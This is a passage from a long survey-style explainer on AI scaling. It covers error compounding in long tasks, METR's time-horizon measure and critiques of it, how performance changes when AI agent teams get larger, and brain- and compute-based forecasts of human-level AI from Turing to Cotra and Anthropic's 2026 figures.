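The models were almost perfectly accurate over many turns when they only looked up numbers or only added pairs of numbers. Their accuracy declined when they had to keep a running total, and declined faster when they also had to look up the numbers.

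One reason is that mistakes lead to more mistakes. To test this, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones containing a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy on turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the worse the models did. They call this self-conditioning. A likely cause is that language models learn to continue a text in the way it has gone so far, and a text full of wrong answers will probably continue with another.

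Making models larger didn't solve this problem. With an error-free history, models with over 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect on turn 100, so they handled the length of the text well. But their accuracy fell as the share of earlier errors rose. This matters for tasks that can still succeed after a mistake, because each mistake makes the next more likely. It doesn't affect the formula's prediction, which counts a task as failed at the first mistake.

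Qwen3 models trained to reason before each answer kept the same accuracy on turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Hiding old turns from a model without this training also reduced the effect of earlier mistakes, but this works only for tasks that don't depend on the distant past. Taking a majority vote among many answers helped only slightly.

In another test, models received a whole list of words at once and had to get the final total right at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even models with hundreds of billions of parameters managed no more than six words. With it, the 2025 models differed greatly:

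| Model | Longest list | Implied error rate per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

The error rates come from applying the formula with 80% in place of 50%. They correspond to accuracies of 99.99% for GPT-5 and 99.81% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a difference that would be too small to notice on most benchmarks but makes the list 18 times as long. These results also show that length can increase greatly without making the model larger, since a model can spend more computation on each answer instead.

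The task is artificial, and real agents can take many different actions and sometimes undo their mistakes. But Sinha and colleagues found signs of self-conditioning in more realistic tests. After reading notes on why agents failed, they judged that between 20% and 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, involved something similar.

### Why better single steps may not be enough

In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) tested the formula's main assumption by chaining school maths problems, so that the answer to one supplied a number for the next. Their main model, a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, solved 83% of single problems. They then trained one copy on single problems and another on chains that grew gradually from one problem to five, rewarding both copies only for a correct final answer.

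| Problems in chain | Expected from the formula | Before training | Trained on single problems | Trained on chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 83% | 87% | 86% |
| 2 | 69% | 35% | 37% | 59% |
| 3 | 57% | 20% | 21% | 36% |
| 4 | 47% | 7% | 7% | 19% |
| 5 | 39% | 4% | 4% | 10% |

Training on single problems raised accuracy on those problems but hardly affected performance on chains. Training on chains produced almost the same accuracy on single problems and more than doubled the success rate on the longest chains. Motwani and colleagues conclude that long tasks need extra skills, such as keeping track of intermediate results, which a model doesn't learn from short ones. These skills carried over to other work, raising the score on AIME 2024, a difficult maths competition, from 5% to 11%.

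Some of the shortfall may arise because inserting one problem's answer into another can produce unusual numbers, which could make the second problem harder than it was on its own. The difference between the two trained models is stronger evidence, because both were tested on the same chains.

The two studies disagree less than they seem to. The model's results before training imply that it solved the second problem only 42% of the time after solving the first, about half its success rate on single problems. The formula could still describe a long task if p were the accuracy measured in the middle of that task. Forecasters who instead take p from a test of single steps could be badly wrong about task length.

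### When an agent can keep improving its work

In much research and engineering, one error doesn't ruin the result, because an agent can keep revising its work and submit its best version. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined how scores rise during such runs on 71 tasks, such as speeding up software and proving theorems. It tested ten models, with four or five on each kind of task.

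The average score rose from 38.3 to 44.9 out of 100 between the end of the first measured interval and the end of the last. Fewer models made the later gains, as the share still improving on a given task fell from 83% in the first interval to 48% in the last.

Zheng and colleagues describe each model's progress with a curve in which the odds (the score divided by 100 minus the score) grow as a power of the time spent. If that power is 0.5, spending four times as long doubles the odds, which raises a score of 50 to 67 but a score of 90 only to 95. Curves fitted to the early part of the runs predicted later scores with a typical error of 2.3 points, compared with 3.1 for assuming that scores stopped rising.

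A model's early score didn't determine how much it gained later. On formal mathematics, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 started with similar scores, which then diverged. In software engineering, results on tests of working with large codebases were more closely correlated with final scores, while results on tests of scientific reasoning were more closely correlated with continued improvement. These correlations are tentative because each comparison included only five models, but they suggest that a single accuracy figure doesn't determine how much a model gains from a longer run.

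### METR's time horizon

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the idea, partly because AI agents seemed to have more trouble stringing steps together than carrying out single steps. A model's 50% time horizon is the human working time of the tasks that it completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

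1. Experts attempt each task against the clock, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times.
2. An AI agent makes six attempts at each task, and a program scores the results.
3. METR fits a curve in which the odds of success fall by a constant factor every time the human working time doubles.
4. The time horizon is the point where the curve crosses 50%.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Solving 1,000 separate one-hour problems wouldn't count as a 1,000-hour task, because many workers could share it out, and adding up 2,000 numbers isn't a long task for the same reason.

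The figures below come from METR's page, Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), and Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress*.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
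| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | about 16 hours |

From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon grew 180-fold in 35 months, doubling about every 4.7 months. METR's original estimate was seven months. Many forecasts of human-level AI extend this trend.

By May 2026 the test was too easy to measure the best models reliably. METR (2026) had acknowledged in January that its enlarged set of tasks contained relatively few that the newest models failed, and it now warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable. Lower estimates were also very uncertain, and the one for Claude Opus 4.6 had a range of 5 to 66 hours.

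METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds in its full title that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities continued to grow exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that required judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the results useful.

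### How far to trust the horizon

Marcus objects that 50% is a low bar. The task-length formula implies that a model with a 12-hour horizon could do only about 10 minutes of work with 99% reliability, but the formula fits METR's data poorly. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. This means many of its failures were due to tasks it couldn't do at all, not to random slips. METR doesn't report horizons at 99% because measuring them would take many more tasks.

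The same proportional increase in time horizon can also represent very different amounts of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) used the results of 26 models to estimate how hard each of METR's 228 tasks was for AI. Difficulty generally rose with the time humans needed, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The relationship might have other undiscovered flat or steep stretches at longer task lengths.

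However, when Nguyen and Fithian estimated each model's ability without converting it to hours, their estimates followed METR's trend almost exactly. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of progress even where the hours on its axis are misleading.

The human times are another source of error. METR averages only the successful attempts, and it uses an expert's estimate for 29% of the tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that counting failed human attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. A consistent error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, since an error that affects all the models equally doesn't change the trend.

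A more serious doubt is whether the tasks resemble real work. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers, because its tasks are contrived and its sample of people is small and biased. A program scores every task, none involves interacting with other people or agents, and few carry penalties for mistakes. METR accepts much of this. It compares the experts it timed to new hires who don't know the project, and it found that agents do substantially worse when someone judges their work as a whole instead of running automatic checks.

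Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He finds much shorter horizons on real research work, and says that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than people had predicted by extending METR's chart. The growth record covers only four months at one company, but performance on real work is closer to what most forecasts try to predict.

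None of these figures gives a scaling exponent, because METR plots horizons against release dates, not model size. Newer models differ from older ones in size, training methods, the tools they can use and how much they reason before answering. Marcus attributes much of the recent progress to tools such as code interpreters. If that is right, larger models may be neither necessary nor sufficient for the horizon to keep doubling.

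## Teams of AI agents: what adding members does

Developers can also enlarge an AI system by adding agents, each a language model with tools such as web search or a code editor. System size is then the number of agents, and capability is usually the share of tasks the team completes. Unlike making a model larger, which nearly always lowers its loss, adding agents quite often makes a team's results worse.

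### Common arrangements and their costs

In the simplest kind of team, several agents attempt the same task without seeing each other's work, and a program pools their answers, for example by majority vote. Other teams have a coordinator that divides the task among workers, checks their results and combines them. In a third kind, all the agents talk to one another, often in rounds of debate. Hybrid teams have a coordinator but also let workers message each other.

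Communication takes more work as a team grows. Among n agents there are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so 5 agents have 10 pairs and 50 agents have 1,225. Each recipient also uses tokens to read a message. A coordinator with 50 workers needs only 50 links, but it has to read 50 reports, and anything it leaves out of its instructions never reaches the workers. Designers can add layers of intermediate coordinators so that no agent reads more than a few reports, but each layer of summaries loses more detail.

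Some work also has to happen in order, however many agents are available. If n agents can share a fraction p of the work and the rest has to happen one step at a time, Amdahl's law gives the greatest possible speed-up:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

When agents can share 90% of the work, a team of five is at most 3.6 times as fast as one agent, and a team of any size is at most 10 times as fast. When they can share only half the work, a team of five is at most 1.7 times as fast, and a team of any size is at most twice as fast.

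In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) tested this on sets of 20 programming tasks, using teams of up to five agents. All the agents in a team ran the same model. The speed-ups generally followed the law. On the sets with the most independent tasks, the typical speed-up was about 2.2, clearly below the law's limit, though teams of Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents came close to it. Even with no coordination overhead and perfectly divisible work, the law allows speed to grow only linearly with team size.

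### Pooling answers

If three agents each answer yes-or-no questions with 70% accuracy and make their errors independently, their majority answer is right 78.4% of the time. This is the chance that all three are right (0.7³, or 34.3%) plus the chance that exactly two are (3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 44.1%). Larger teams are more accurate, but only if their errors are independent.

| Agents | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, fully shared errors |
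|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 70% |
| 5 | 84% | 70% |
| 11 | 92% | 70% |

If all the agents make the same mistakes, the extra votes add nothing. Voting can also lower accuracy, since a majority of 11 independent agents, each with 40% accuracy, would be right only 25% of the time.

Copies of one model fall somewhere between these extremes, because they learned from the same text. A standard formula from statistics converts N correlated agents into an equivalent number of independent ones:

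effective team size = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between any two agents' answers, from 0 for independent to 1 for identical. If ρ is 0.5, 30 agents are equivalent to 1.9 independent ones, and adding more agents can't raise that number above 2.

*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) measured the effective size of teams of up to 30 agents, mostly small models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. On hard arithmetic word problems, 30 agents that revised their answers without seeing anyone else's produced about as much variety as 6 independent agents. When the agents debated, the equivalent fell to 1.8 agents. On hard multiple-choice questions, 30 debating agents produced no more variety than one agent.

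Agents that all answer correctly also agree completely, so agreement isn't bad in itself. But Bertalanič and Fortuna also measured how closely the agents matched in which questions they got right and wrong. By that measure, the effective team size levelled off whether or not the agents debated. Of the changes they tried, only mixing different models raised this limit.

### A controlled comparison

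*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic study of agent teams. It compares a single agent with teams whose members work independently, work under a coordinator, all talk to one another, or use a mix of these approaches. The study used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the strongest of which were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The revised version covers 260 combinations of model, arrangement and benchmark, all with the same prompts and tools and a similar total budget for reasoning.

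| Task | One agent | Independent team | Team with coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| Office work | 63% | 56% | 62% |
| Web research | 32% | 21% | 32% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| Command-line work | 34% | 35% | 28% |

The study's often-quoted 80.8% improvement is the gain on financial analysis, and its 70% loss is the relative drop in Minecraft, from 57% to 17%. Across all the tasks and team arrangements, the average change was close to zero. Agents that all talked to each other scored 35% on web research and 66% on office work, slightly better than a single agent on both.

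The two extremes occurred because the financial tasks were easier to divide among agents than the Minecraft tasks. In the financial tasks, one agent could study the news while others read company filings and assessed the effects on operations. In Minecraft, a single agent could make a wall by looking up the recipe, placing the blocks and crafting them. A coordinated team assigned separate agents to research the recipe, check the inventory and do the crafting, although looking up the recipe was instant and every agent could already see the inventory.

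Such coordination used up the teams' budgets. A single agent took about 7 turns of reasoning per task, a coordinated team took 28 and a hybrid team took 44. Kim and colleagues estimate that the number of turns grows as roughly the number of agents to the power 1.7, so doubling the team more than triples the turns. This superlinear growth is in the turns used, not in capability. They conclude that, with a fixed total budget, each agent in a team of more than three or four has too little left for its own reasoning.

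### How errors spread

Kim and colleagues also report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 7.8 times for all-talking teams and 4.4 times for coordinated ones. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused, based on records of what the agents did. The teams failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as the single agent. They couldn't have failed 17 times as often, because the single agent already failed on about half the tasks.

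A coordinator can catch a worker's mistake before it reaches the final answer. The independent teams had no such check. They didn't vote either, because the program just joined their outputs together, so their poor results are not evidence against majority voting. Error amplification by itself no longer predicted performance once the statistical analysis controlled for other differences between the teams, such as efficiency.

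### The 45% rule

The study's best-known conclusion is that a team tends to help when a single agent completes less than about 45% of the tasks and tends to hurt above that level. The figure comes from a fitted formula in which one term raises predicted performance as agents are added and another lowers it, by more the better a single agent already performs. The two terms cancel at about 45%. However, the estimate of the first term was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, so the true threshold could be far from 45%.

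In 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, the rule correctly predicted whether the best team would beat a single agent, but each test had only 20 tasks. In the 2026 journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, Kim and colleagues call it "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle".

Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested the rule on customer service, using six models and about 7,950 simulated conversations. Each team had a coordinator that talked to the customer, an agent that used the database and an adviser on company policy. The team did worse than a single agent in 12 of 13 valid comparisons and tied in the other. In the two cases where the rule predicted that a team would help, the team scored 13 and 22 points lower. With no budget limit, the team at best matched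 the single agent and used 5.5 times as many tokens.

The team's design was partly to blame. The coordinator couldn't see the descriptions of the database tools. When the database agent was told to change records, it followed the order exactly only about a quarter of the time. The results support using a single agent by default for this kind of work, but they can't show whether teams help less as models improve.

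Yang and Shi also point out that if a single agent gets lucky on a small test, it looks more capable and the team's advantage over it looks smaller. Ability and team advantage can therefore seem related when they aren't. To avoid this, they measured each model's ability on separate tasks, but the resulting estimate was too uncertain to confirm or rule out that the team's advantage declines as ability rises.

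### Does the advantage come from teamwork or from extra computation?

In many earlier reports of successful teams, the team used more computation than the single agent it was compared with. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) found that, given the same reasoning budget, one agent matched or beat five team designs on questions that require combining several facts. Teams became competitive only when the researchers made it harder for the single agent to use the information in its context.

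A simple vote can also work better than a team of agents. In *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026) had one model answer each question five times and took the most common answer. This generally did better than automatically designed teams, some of which cost ten times as much. Using a better model also helped more than using a team. GPT-5 with voting beat the most sophisticated teams of GPT-4o agents while using less than half the tokens.

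The main exception was a set of very hard maths questions, where GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did better in teams but weaker models didn't. This partly fits the 45% rule, since a hard test leaves even a strong model plenty of room to improve. But the weaker models had more room still, so agents may need a minimum level of ability before teamwork helps. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, 2026) also found that teams need a sufficiently capable model.

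Jwalapuram and colleagues then designed a team by hand for a financial task that splits neatly by investor. Ordinary code assigned the work and compared the results, so the agents didn't have to coordinate. This team beat the automatically designed ones, and it usually balanced accuracy and cost better than voting did.

More capable models aren't necessarily better teammates. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* describes research in which the best coding agents lost nearly half their capability when they had to share work with a partner. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* found that capability didn't predict cooperation among eight models, even though the models were instructed to help and gave up nothing by doing so. *Organizational Principles Enable Collective Intelligence in Embodied AI* (2026) found that some medium-sized models made better teams than larger ones in simulated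 wildfire tasks.

### Larger teams

Kim and colleagues tried teams of up to nine agents. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, results peaked at seven agents, while coordinated teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro gained little beyond five. In *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026), larger teams generally did better, but a team of five Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents overtook a team of seven after about five tasks.

In *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?*, Shaw describes an NTT Research experiment with up to 128 agents. Each agent saw only a small part of a flag, and the group had to work out which country it belonged to. Accuracy rose up to 16 agents, levelled off at 32 and then declined. In one run, 16 agents agreed on the right country, while 64 split into two camps. Larger groups saw more of the flag, but they also produced more support for wrong answers, which the agents then repeated to each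 other.

The best team size depended on the task and the team's design. In the flag game, results improved considerably when a single stronger model made the final decision, and also when a team of eight mixed two models. But in Kim and colleagues' tests, coordinated teams of mixed models scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams made up only of the stronger model.

### The predicted threshold of excess complexity

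*Over the Edge of Chaos?* (Susnjak, McIntosh and colleagues, 2024) predicted a more drastic failure, in which an AI system becomes unstable once its complexity passes a critical threshold. The paper supports this prediction with a computer simulation. It draws on the idea that brains work best at the boundary between order and disorder, and that too much disorder can cause conditions such as epilepsy.

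The simulation consists of 2 to 20 numbers that represent benchmark scores, and it doesn't include an AI system. Each score starts at random between 0 and 0.7 and changes at every step by a random amount that is positive on average, so the scores tend to rise. Once their average passes 0.8, the program switches to random changes that average zero, and the scores fluctuate without tending to rise.

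Susnjak and colleagues therefore assumed the instability rather than discovering it. They call their choice of 0.8 an "arbitrary marker", and if they had chosen 0.6, the instability would have started at 0.6. Their method for detecting the threshold succeeded in about 95% of new simulations with 20 benchmarks, but it detected only the rule change they had programmed in.

Susnjak and colleagues also treat the average benchmark score as a measure of complexity, so a system that scores high enough counts as too complex. Real models have since reached the top of many benchmarks without their scores starting to fluctuate at random. The researchers thought language models would probably level off before reaching the threshold, because the models couldn't truly reason or plan. That looks wrong too, now that such models have proved new theorems.

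No real AI system appears to have shown a threshold of this kind. The flag game comes closest, but its decline was gradual and came from conflicting messages between agents. Operators could avoid the decline by using fewer agents or a better manager. This result doesn't suggest that making a single model larger would make it unstable.

### The case for large collectives

Genewein and colleagues describe large collectives of agents as one of four possible routes from human-level AI to superintelligence, meaning a system more capable than large organisations of people. They estimate that effective compute, which combines physical computation with gains from better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. If that continued for a decade, developers could run 10 billion copies of an AI for every one they can run today. Even if spending didn't grow, cheaper hardware and better algorithms would allow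 about a million copies.

A large organisation can do things none of its members could do alone, because they specialise, check each other's work and together hold more information than one person can. AI agents could do the same, and a task too big for one agent's context might be possible only for a team.

Adding agents helps most when checking an answer is much easier than finding it. Suppose each agent has a 1% chance of solving a problem, and a program can reliably recognise a correct solution. With 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%, and with 300 it is 95%. A majority vote would be useless because nearly all the answers would be wrong. The 63% and 95% figures hold only if each attempt has a real chance of succeeding, and copies of one model may all be missing the same idea.

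Agents that share partial results can do better than agents that make separate attempts. *WybeCoder* (2026) describes a system in which agents write verified programs by dividing a problem into smaller goals and sharing their progress. Giving one team more computation was better than starting a second team until the first had made about 1,200 calls to the model. For agents that worked in sequence, this was true only up to about 22 calls.

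Teams of different models have also done well. The *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained to direct several frontier models, and reports that it surpassed the publicly accessible models on a range of benchmarks. Some of that gain may come from choosing the best model for each question, which doesn't require the models to work together.

Companies already use large teams. According to *Avalon-M1* (2026), Kimi's Agent Swarm grew from up to 100 sub-agents to 300 between one version and the next. But the number of agents alone doesn't show how much they achieve. Anthropic attributed most of the gain from its team of research agents to the extra tokens they used. In another project, running 16 agents in parallel stopped speeding up the work when they all ran into the same bug.

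Extra tokens are still a good reason to use a team if a single agent can't use them. Experiments with a fixed budget show whether a team is more efficient, but a company with a deadline may care more about whether 100 agents can finish work that one agent couldn't finish in time. Most of these experiments also used models with no special training for teamwork. *Avalon-M1* describes training agents with rewards for the group's results, which could reduce coordination overhead. It is unknown whether that would let teams of hundreds keep improving on tasks that don't divide easily.

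## Forecasts of human-level AI based on size

To forecast human-level AI from size, forecasters estimate how large a system must be to match a person and how fast systems are growing, then calculate when systems will reach that size. Most have based their estimate of the required size on the human brain, the only system known to have human-level intelligence.

### Turing's storage estimate

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing predicted that in about fifty years a computer with about 10<sup>9</sup> bits of storage could imitate a person in typed conversation. He expected that an average questioner would have at most a 70% chance of correctly identifying the computer after five minutes.

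Estimates of the brain's storage at the time ranged from 10<sup>10</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> bits. Turing favoured the low end and thought that most of it held visual impressions, so a machine that only had to converse could work with less. For comparison, he gave the size of one edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* as about 2 × 10<sup>9</sup> bits.

Someone also had to fill that storage. Turing wrote about 1,000 digits of program a day, so 60 people working every day for 50 years would write 60 × 50 × 365 × 1,000, or about 1.1 billion digits. That would be enough if none of their work was thrown away. Under this plan, the design is as large as the finished system. Turing wanted a quicker method and suggested building a machine like a child's mind, then teaching it. He compared a child's brain to a notebook with little mechanism and many blank pages. Most of the stored bits would then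 come from learning.

Hardware met Turing's forecast almost exactly. Ordinary personal computers had about 10<sup>9</sup> bits of memory by 2000, but no program of the time could use it to pass his test. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that questioners in five-minute tests took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, above the 30% that Turing's standard requires.

Cyc was roughly a test of the plan to write everything by hand. It took 2,000 person-years, two-thirds of Turing's estimate, and used about 12 times the storage he estimated, assuming 50 characters per assertion, but it didn't produce general intelligence. Language models are much closer to Turing's child machine.

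The roboticist Hans Moravec based a forecast on the brain's speed instead of its storage. In *Mind Children* (1988) he estimated that speed at about 10<sup>13</sup> operations per second and expected supercomputers to reach it by 2010. They reached it by 2002, but nobody knew then how to program one to think. Both men were roughly right about hardware, but their hardware estimates were little help in predicting when the software would arrive.

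### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra wrote a far more detailed forecast, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), for the funder Open Philanthropy. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra asked how much computation it would take to train such an AI with the methods of 2020, and when someone could afford it.

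Cotra started from her colleague Joe Carlsmith's estimate that 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second are probably enough to do what a human brain does. Carlsmith considered anything from 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> plausible. Cotra allowed a machine ten times the central figure, because engineers might use computation less efficiently than evolution does. She then used several yardsticks to estimate how much computation it would take to train such a machine.

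The lowest estimate is based on one person's learning. A brain that performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second for 10<sup>9</sup> seconds, or about 32 years, performs 10<sup>24</sup> operations in total. That much computing cost about $10 million in 2020, so taken literally, the estimate implied that human-level AI was already affordable. Cotra raised the figure a lot because a machine doesn't start with everything that evolution built into a newborn's brain.

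Most of her weight went on a network about as large as the brain, with around 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> parameters. From the scaling laws of the time, she estimated that the number of training examples a network needs grows as its parameters to the power of about 0.8. The length of each example matters too. A model that predicts the next word finds out immediately whether it was right, but a model that runs a company might have to wait a year. The calculation is:

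training compute = operations per second × number of examples × seconds per example

At 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second and, as a round number, 10<sup>15</sup> examples, training needs 10<sup>31</sup> operations if each example lasts a second, about 4 × 10<sup>34</sup> if it lasts an hour, and about 3 × 10<sup>38</sup> if it lasts a year.

The genome yardstick still assumes a network that runs at the brain's speed, but with only about 750 million parameters, one for each byte of the genome. It treats evolution as a search for a good genome that tested each candidate over a lifetime. With 400,000 times fewer parameters, the network needs about 30,000 times fewer examples, given the exponent of 0.8. If each example lasts a year, training needs about 10<sup>34</sup> operations.

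The evolution yardstick is the total computation done by animals' nervous systems since the first ones appeared. This is about 10<sup>41</sup> operations, based on about 10<sup>25</sup> operations per second for 10<sup>16</sup> seconds.

| Yardstick | Rough training compute with 2020 methods | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|
| One lifetime of learning | 10<sup>24</sup>, before adjustment | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, short examples | 10<sup>31</sup> | 20% |
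| Brain-sized network, medium examples | 4 × 10<sup>34</sup> | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, long examples | 3 × 10<sup>38</sup> | 15% |
| Genome | 10<sup>34</sup> | 10% |
| Evolution | 10<sup>41</sup> | 10% |

Cotra kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that all the yardsticks are too low. (The compute figures for the networks and the genome follow from the round numbers above, so they differ somewhat from her own.)

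To get a date, she assumed that the price of computing would halve every 2.5 years and the computation needed would halve every two to three years as algorithms improved. She expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion in 2025, with the cost doubling every two years until it reached 1% of the economy. Her median date for transformative AI was about 2050.

The forecasts can still be useful even though the yardsticks differ by a factor of 10<sup>17</sup>. Under these assumptions, the computation that developers could afford, adjusted for better algorithms, grows about 2.5-fold a year, so a thousandfold error in the computation required moves the date by only about eight years.

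Yudkowsky objected in a 2021 essay that the amount of computation a brain uses is almost useless for estimating how much a completely different design needs. He also argued that the requirement falls whenever someone finds a better method, so it isn't a fixed quantity that researchers could learn from biology. Cotra's model did allow for better methods, but only as a slow and steady reduction in the requirement.

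In August 2022 Cotra brought her median forward to about 2040, partly because AI that could automate AI research would be enough to transform the world and might need only short training examples. In November 2023 she estimated that AI able to do 99% of the jobs people did remotely in 2020 was about 13 years away, or around 2036. This was a slightly different milestone, but both updates moved the date earlier, so her original inputs were probably too pessimistic.

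### Capability in proportion to training compute

A simpler model drops the yardsticks and assumes that capability is proportional to the total computation a brain or network has used in learning, which makes the scaling exponent 1. The model fits a rough ranking of capability, since a raven's brain does more computing in a lifetime than a honeybee's and less than a person's.

Carlsmith's range implies that a human brain performs 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 32 years. GPT-3's training in 2020 took about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, and Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model, took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup>. The forecast therefore implied that human-level AI would arrive by 2025 at the latest. By then, the best AI models were better than most people at many kinds of written work and much worse at others, so the forecast was wrong, but closer than most long-range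 forecasts.

Its main weakness is the step from a ranking, in which more computation always goes with more ability, to a proportion. The ranking is consistent with any exponent above zero, such as 1 or 0.3. The model also has to exclude computation that doesn't produce learning. The world's cryptocurrency miners have performed more operations than any training run, but this hasn't made their machines more intelligent. Restricting the model to efficient learners would exclude mining, but the model would still leave out changes in efficiency as researchers find better methods.

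### Training compute and capability in 2026

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published figures on how the company's models had improved since 2023. The post was a reply to OpenAI, which had published its own figures in November. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that set new records, with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). In March 2025, however, Anthropic had said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was below 10<sup>26</sup> and that future models would be "much bigger", according to a note posted by Willison (2025).

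Kaplan attributes most of the growth in capability to better algorithms. According to a longer account on a Chinese news site, 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan also thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10<sup>26</sup> operations in one run. But Kaplan calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers also need it for experiments, for generating training data and for reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results). A forecast based on the size of the largest run leaves out the computing power used for the experiments behind it.

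The published figures also show how much a model's capability can change while its pretraining loss stays the same. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The capability score is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
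| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The two companies measured loss on different text, so only models from the same company are comparable. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower, because o3 had much more reinforcement learning. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A forecast of capability based only on pretraining loss would have predicted almost no progress in that period.

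Measuring gains from algorithms requires a scale for comparing old and new models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built one by linking benchmarks through models tested on more than one of them, without assuming any relation between capability and training compute. They estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls about sixfold a year, a figure Genewein and colleagues cite. Older estimates were closer to threefold. At the sixfold rate, the computation needed halves about every five months, whereas Cotra had assumed it would halve every two to three years.

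A simplified version of Cotra's model shows how much the algorithmic gain matters. It assumes that the goal needs 10<sup>34</sup> operations with 2020 methods. Computing starts at 10<sup>17</sup> operations per dollar in 2020, and prices and spending then follow her assumptions. The largest run in 2025 therefore uses 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> physical operations, close to the estimate for Grok 4. Only the algorithmic gain differs between the rows.

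| Fall in computation needed | 2025 run in 2020-equivalent operations | Year the goal becomes affordable |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold a year (halving every 2.5 years) | 1.6 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 2042 |
| 3-fold a year | 1 × 10<sup>29</sup> | 2032 |
| 6-fold a year | 3 × 10<sup>30</sup> | 2028 |

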